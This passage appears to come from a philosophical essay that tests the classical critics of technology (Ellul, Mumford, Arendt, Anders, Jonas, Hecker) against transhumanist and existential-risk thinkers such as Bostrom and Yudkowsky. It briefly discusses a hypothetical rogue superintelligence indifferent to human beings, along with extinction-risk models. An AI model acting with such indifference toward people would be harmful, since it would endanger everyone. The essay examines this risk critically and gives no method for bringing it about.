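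Yudkowsky and Soares would probably quarrel with the Church long before a halt to AI development ended. They hope to use the halt to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment, which Yudkowsky sees as the way out of the emergency. The quickest methods might involve selecting or editing embryos. The Church opposes this, and a Catholic would see it as another case of what the halt was meant to prevent.

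They would also disagree about how long to wait. A halt of two hundred years would be a disaster for most transhumanists now alive, who would die before it ended. A Catholic could bear the wait calmly. Catholics have a duty to care for the dying, but they do not regard mortality as a problem for engineers to solve, and they believe that death is not the end.

The worst split would come if safety research succeeded. Suppose scientists agreed they could build superintelligence safely, and governments took "strong public buy-in" to mean the support of two-thirds of voters. If 40% of voters thought making such a mind was wrong however safe it was, support could not exceed 60% and the prohibition would stay. Moore's objection would still stand even though Bengio's condition had been met. The transhumanists would then have helped to create what Bostrom calls a crunch, with the votes of people who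 do not think it is a disaster.

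## How the classical critics judged posthuman ambitions

In 1960 the Paris weekly *L'Express* printed forecasts by American and Russian scientists of life in the year 2000. Ellul replied at the end of a revised edition of *The Technological Society*, asking how the scientists would get everybody else to go along with their plans for the species (The Frailest Thing, *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). The scientists hoped for much of what transhumanists want, so his reply is a fair guide to what he would have told Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

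### Ellul on the golden age

The forecasts promised routine trips to the moon, synthetic food and an end to disease. Machines would send knowledge to the nervous system in coded messages, so nobody would need to study. Natural reproduction would be illegal, and the geneticist Hermann Muller wanted women to carry embryos made from the stored eggs and sperm of outstanding people, preferably ones who had been dead long enough to be judged fairly.

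Ellul complained that nobody asked how society would get from the present to the future the scientists promised. He spent little time on whether that future was possible. He asked how anyone would stop people from having children in the usual way, and where the billion and a half people who lived by farming would go once nobody needed their work. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship could make these changes, and that the scientists were naive to promise freedom as well.

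Ellul was partly wrong to think that such methods would require a dictator. The first test-tube baby was born in 1978, and millions of couples have since chosen to use the method. In 1980 Robert Graham, a Californian businessman, opened a sperm bank inspired by Muller's idea, but it had produced only about 200 children when it closed in 1999. Ellul was probably right that a breeding plan for the whole species would need force. But most transhumanists offer people a choice, and choice has worked well enough for fertility treatment. Superintelligence is different, because one laboratory could impose it on everybody who had refused it.

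He also asked who would judge which people were outstanding. He expected the scientists to appoint themselves as judges and doubted they would think a Rimbaud or a Nietzsche worth preserving. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition partly to stop programmers from appointing themselves in this way.

Ellul objected to a prediction by one specialist in nervous diseases that doctors would be able to produce an impression of happiness without any real basis. He asked why anyone should promise people comfort, knowledge and good food if they could be happy in the worst poverty. Yudkowsky would share the objection, since he thinks a mind that merely feels it has made a discovery has lost something. Ellul's question is harder to answer for someone who values only pleasant experience. If engineers could set an artificial being's happiness directly, Shiller's successors would need no art,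 friendship or science, except where these helped to keep the machines running.

Ellul would also have distrusted the plan to use AI to make AI safe. He quoted the writer Robert Jungk, who thought that nobody could make "interstellar man" out of existing people, so machines would have to make up for human shortcomings, the best examples being "thinking machines". Ellul called such remedies "techniques of the second degree, and nothing more", but this doesn't show that they fail, since a thermostat is also a device for controlling another device and usually works.

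Ellul might not have believed in a rogue superintelligence. In *The Technological System*, he dismissed frightening visions such as *2001* and Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*, in which a computer rules a city. He thought it a mistake to attribute human traits to technologies or to imagine that they could develop indefinitely. Yudkowsky's argument requires neither assumption, because the machine he fears need not resemble a person and its development could stop at some point well beyond human ability.

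### Mumford and Arendt on escaping the human condition

Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote *2001*, predicted that machines would succeed us in a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962) called "The Obsolescence of Man". Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, expected human minds to converge into a single planetary consciousness. Mumford criticised both men in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). He saw Teilhard's planetary mind as another megamachine, with people reduced to its cells. Mumford cared most about people directing their own development, so the same objection would apply to uploaded minds that merged so completely that none of them could refuse to take part, but not to a 300-year-old who still made her own decisions.

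By 1975 Mumford sounded much like a present-day campaigner. In a passage quoted in a boundary 2 essay, he wrote that "our runaway science and technics" had become humanity's main problem. Yudkowsky could say the same of AI, but he would not say it of science as a whole.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt discussed proposals to create life in a test tube and to breed "superior human beings" from frozen germ cells. She suspected that the hope of living far beyond a hundred also came from a wish to escape the human condition. The future man whom scientists promised seemed to her to be rebelling against human existence "as it has been given". Hudson's *The Dystopia of Knowledge* (2014) describes him as released from earthly ties.

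This is unconvincing as a claim about motive, because a woman of 99 who would like to meet her great-great-grandchild is not rebelling against anything. But Arendt did not doubt that scientists could do what they promised. She thought that whether to do it was a political question, which neither professional scientists nor professional politicians should settle for everyone else. She also avoided the humanism charge more carefully than most of her contemporaries, by distinguishing the human condition from human nature. She wrote that people who emigrated to another planet and lived under conditions they had made themselves would still be human.

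Arendt's own philosophy offers a better objection to very long lives. Margaret Canovan, in her introduction to *The Human Condition*, stresses Arendt's belief that politics takes place among many different people, each able to start something new. Arendt thought that this capacity enters the world with every birth. Suppose superintelligence reduced the yearly death rate to 0.07%, as Bostrom's 2026 model assumes, and the population stayed at 8 billion. Only 5.6 million people would die each year, so only that many could be born, compared with about 130 million now. About one person in 70 would be under 20, compared with roughly one in three today.

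In a world with so few newcomers, prevailing ideas might be very hard to change. Bostrom could answer that space has room for more people, and that medicine might keep old minds as flexible as young ones. Either would help, but a transhumanist needs one of them to be true. Saying that each person would be glad of the extra years does not answer Arendt, because her worry is about what would happen to the world they shared.

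### Are transhumanists ashamed of having been born?

Arendt's first husband, Günther Anders, gave a less flattering explanation of the wish to remake people. *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) begins with a visit to a technology exhibition in 1942. Anders noticed that his companion had hidden his hands behind his back, as if such clumsy old instruments did not belong among precise machines. Anders called this feeling Promethean shame, the embarrassment of having been born instead of made. It makes people judge themselves by the standards of their own products. In a passage Hecker quotes, he thought the legend of Icarus needed a new moral, that the wings could conquer the skies if only they could drop Icarus as ballast.

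To many readers, Anders seems to have anticipated the present. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (2019) discusses his idea alongside Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicted that humans would merge with machines. Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* recommends him to readers tired of the tech industry's talk of the end times.

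To tell Promethean shame from an ordinary wish for something better, we can ask whether the complaint would make sense if there were no machines. Sappho complained about old age some 2,600 years ago because her knees would no longer carry her when she wanted to dance, and someone who wants a cure for ageing today can have the same reason. Promethean shame therefore explains little about Yudkowsky's sickly 120-year-old. But nobody felt that people exchanged information too slowly until computers did it faster. If someone wants a brain implant mainly to keep up with AI, they are measuring themselves against a machine, and Anders's diagnosis fits.

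Anders's criticism fits some successionists even better. Moravec advised humanity to bow out when it could no longer contribute, which treats people much like obsolete machines. The criticism fits Sutton less easily because he says people should feel proud. But Anders called the modern attitude "arrogant self-degradation", since people who despise themselves as faulty constructions also believe they are brilliant enough to build something perfect. This combination does occur, but people can also be proud of what they create without despising themselves, as parents can be proud of a daughter who plays the piano better than they do.

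Hecker also finds the shame in research on existential risk, citing two 2017 papers by Torres, who then still belonged to the field. Torres expected weapons that could kill everyone to come within reach of small groups and individuals, and wanted researchers to study who would use them. Others proposed remedies. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wondered whether genetics might one day identify likely criminals before they acted. The Oxford philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu suggested drugs or genetic changes to improve people's morals. Hecker objects that this reverses means and ends, because people who built machines to serve them would now have to alter themselves to make the machines safe.

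The reversal is real, but shame need not be its cause. Someone who locks a gun cabinet is worried about murder, not ashamed of humanity. People can also adjust the technology instead of themselves, as Yudkowsky and Soares want to do through an international halt. Their support for raising human intelligence fits the diagnosis better, because people who can't manage a machine would be improving themselves until they could.

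### Jonas's duty to keep humanity in existence

Hans Jonas studied with Heidegger alongside Arendt and Anders. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that human power over nature has grown so much that people now have a duty their ancestors never needed. He thought they must ensure that human beings exist in the future and live genuinely human lives, in keeping with what he called the "image of man".

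Jonas based this duty on the fact that only human beings, as far as anyone knows, can take responsibility for anything, so responsibility would disappear if they died out. He did not base it on the happiness of future people, who have no claim to be created. He would therefore object even if everyone freely agreed to stop having children. Torres would accept that choice, and a person-affecting theory gives no grounds to condemn it. A few million people who carried on for as long as the Earth stayed habitable would fulfil the duty, so Jonas, unlike Bostrom, did not need to estimate how many lives the stars could support.

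Jonas also argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. They may risk everything to avert a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good. That would rule out launching superintelligence at a 19% risk of killing everyone, even though launching is the recommended choice in Bostrom's model under some assumptions. Bostrom would say that 170,000 deaths a day are already an evil worth averting. Jonas could reply that humanity survives these deaths, so although a patient may accept dangerous surgery for himself, he may not accept such a risk for the whole species.

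Jonas's rule gives much clearer advice than most of the older critics offered, but it works less well when both choices could lead to extinction. If people needed superintelligence to stop an engineered plague, there would be a bad forecast for building it and another for doing without it, and the rule gives no way to decide which to believe.

The "image of man" leaves Jonas open to the charge of humanism. If it means the capacity for responsibility, a posthuman who kept her promises for a thousand years would have it, and perhaps a machine could too. If it also includes ageing and death, Jonas has assumed a human essence. He leaned towards the second view when he warned that abolishing death would mean abolishing birth and leave a world without youth. But some of his examples rely only on the first. He objected to giving schoolchildren drugs to make them willing to learn, because this would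 bypass their own reasons for learning. That objection doesn't depend on any view about the human body, and it applies directly to drugs for moral improvement.

### Existential risk as an optimisation problem

In a Cambridge dissertation, Hecker applies the ideas of Heidegger, Arendt and Anders to the study of existential risk, the field that Bostrom founded. Hecker argues that this field turns the future into a problem of technological optimisation, and that its researchers measure everything else by what technology could achieve.

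The argument starts from the researchers' own assumptions. Sooner or later an asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption or the dying sun would kill everybody who was unprepared. With good enough technology, people could prevent or survive any of these, so extinction from natural causes would be a failure to prepare. The physicist David Deutsch gives the example of people who froze to death on top of the materials for a fire. He says their deeper problem was ignorance, not the weather. On this view people must keep developing technology or perish. But the researchers also expect new technology to be the greatest danger for the foreseeable future. The remaining task is to find the safest order in which to invent things, and ethics and politics become aids to that task.

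In a thought experiment by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both then at Bostrom's institute, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and lasts for thousands of years, until a volcano kills everyone. They say that the regime was the existential catastrophe, because once it took over, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Hecker concludes that existential catastrophe and the end of technological development have become the same thing.

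That conclusion is too strong, because stopping for a while is different from stopping for good. Ord estimated the natural risk of extinction at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a halt of a thousand years would add a risk of about 0.1%, and people could expect to last roughly a million years with no new defences. They could also build telescopes to look for asteroids while banning superintelligence. The assumptions Hecker lists therefore give people a reason to develop some technologies eventually, but they don't require anyone to hurry or to develop everything.

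Hecker is more convincing about the goal. Bostrom describes "technological maturity" as a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum possible. This definition leaves out what would be worth doing with that power, so Hecker raises Heidegger's questions, "what for? - where to? and what then?" Bostrom gives answers elsewhere, such as happy lives and friendship, but if those are the goal, maximum control matters only as far as it serves them.

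The chapter on AI describes an unexpected agreement between Yudkowsky and Anders. Yudkowsky once wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else. Anders had imagined that if the atom bomb could speak, it would say it didn't care whether the world existed. Both men feared something that would see a person and a stone alike as just material, and Heidegger feared that people were coming to see the world this way themselves. Hecker argues that alignment researchers have rediscovered the problem in technical form, because a machine that deals in atoms would have to learn which arrangements of atoms are human beings before it could care about people.

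That difficulty looked greater in 2018 than it does now. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with words for people, houses and promises rather than with descriptions of atoms. Such a model can identify a human being easily enough, but Yudkowsky worries that it might still not care about that person.

Hecker also notices that some researchers place great hope in the technology they fear. Anders thought the nuclear age would be humanity's last, because people could never unlearn how to destroy themselves. In 2008 Yudkowsky called the present a dangerous adolescence and described smarter-than-human intelligence as the way out. Hecker compares this hope to the titan Atlas hoping to build a machine that will hold up the sky for him. The comparison fits Yudkowsky's 2008 view, though he has since stopped urging anyone to build such an intelligence.

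### Could anything count against the diagnosis?

Heidegger wrote that even to reckon with catastrophe and destruction was "merely technological behaviour". If so, people who are alarmed by technology exhibit this behaviour just as enthusiasts do. The same criticism would have applied to Yudkowsky when he was racing towards the Singularity and when he was trying to ban it. It therefore can't explain why he changed his mind, and it is hard to see what he could do to avoid it.

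Heidegger described an alternative, *Gelassenheit* or "releasement", which means using devices without letting them dictate how one lives. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether someone had achieved it, since a person might take an anti-ageing drug calmly or refuse it out of a frantic need for control. Anders grew impatient with this part of Heidegger's thought, protesting that in an age of death camps and nuclear weapons the task was to save actual human beings, not "being". He spent decades campaigning against the bomb, and would presumably have sympathized somewhat with people who campaign against superintelligence, even those who are transhumanists.

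Hecker's version is easier to test because it makes claims about what a group of researchers believe. If they all treated technological possibility as the measure of the future, none would regard a future without much new technology as a success. But Cremer and Kemp would not count their billion quiet years as a catastrophe. They also accuse the dominant approach of technological determinism, without relying on Heidegger's account of technology. Hecker's description therefore fits Bostrom's early papers much better than extinction researchers as a whole.

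Critics in Heidegger's tradition have often traced the will to master nature to a craving to remake whatever is given. Hecker concedes, however, that the people who study existential risk may simply want humanity to survive, a common-sense wish far older than modern technology.

Hecker replies that such people still face a dilemma. If they take human value for granted, they can't treat technology as a neutral tool, because technological thinking sets no fixed limits and would open humanity itself to redesign. If they treat technology as neutral, they have no firm basis for valuing humanity. But Yudkowsky can easily accept the first half of the dilemma, since he hardly regards powerful machines as neutral.

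A transhumanist can extend Hecker's concession from survival to health and longer life. A mother whose child has leukaemia wants the child to live. She would want this just as much in a village with no doctor, and her reason isn't that a healthy child is a more efficient use of resources. A man of 90 may want ten more years because he loves his wife and hasn't finished his book, which would have been good reasons at 40. Both can answer Heidegger's "what for?" without mentioning control over nature, so they can want powerful technology without making it their measure.

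This is the opponents' best answer to the critics, and it covers most of what ordinary people would want from a posthuman future. It doesn't cover the wish to become posthuman for its own sake, or Verdon's wish to serve the physics of the universe. It also shows only that the goods are worth having, while several of the critics' objections concern what people would have to do to get them.

### Objections that need no lost past

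Transhumanists often point out that tools have always changed people. Ellul largely agreed. He doubted that many people still believed in a human essence independent of its surroundings, and he refused to call human character sacred, because nobody understands very well what it is. But he made two replies that don't require an essence. First, the fact that one influence has shaped people is no reason for them to submit to another. Second, the loose pressure of neighbours is different from a technique that experts have designed to produce a particular result. Nobody intended farming to reshape the human jaw, so the fact that it did is little help in deciding whether a company should redesign human moods.

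He also saw a problem with free choice. Once experts define a normal level of performance, nobody has to meet it, but those who don't will lose whenever they compete with those who do. Suppose half of all surgeons took a drug that let them operate for 20 hours without a mistake. Hospitals would soon prefer them, and patients would be right to agree. The other surgeons could still refuse the drug, but they might have to give up surgery. A transhumanist could point out that literacy had much the same effect, and few people regret it. The comparison is fair for some enhancements, but it means that the promise of individual choice needs support, such as laws about what employers may demand.

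Ellul thought the combined effect of many techniques mattered more than any one of them. He compared them to theatre spotlights that converge on a single person. Each expert can honestly say his own technique does no harm, but no one is responsible for the combined effect. Ellul thought the experts, if challenged, would all say they were working for "Man", by which they meant nobody in particular. Bostrom's concern for the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life is at least as abstract. His recent paper on timing is less open to this complaint, since it counts only people who already exist.

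Anders's most useful idea also doesn't depend on nostalgia. Schwarz explains in *Technological Totalitarianism* that Anders objected to people making products out of all proportion to human needs, not to their living in an artificial world. Anders also argued that people can now produce effects far larger than they can imagine or feel. Nearly anyone can picture the death of one friend, but nobody can picture 1.5 billion deaths, which is about the average toll of a 19% chance of killing 8 billion people.

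Bostrom could reply that people need arithmetic because some outcomes are too big to imagine. Numbers let them compare those outcomes, and a doctor who relied on feeling alone would neglect most of her patients. But someone who can't imagine an outcome may also fail to notice what the calculation leaves out. Bostrom's launch models, for example, omit concern for later generations, though almost anyone who pictured the end of their own town would think first of its children.
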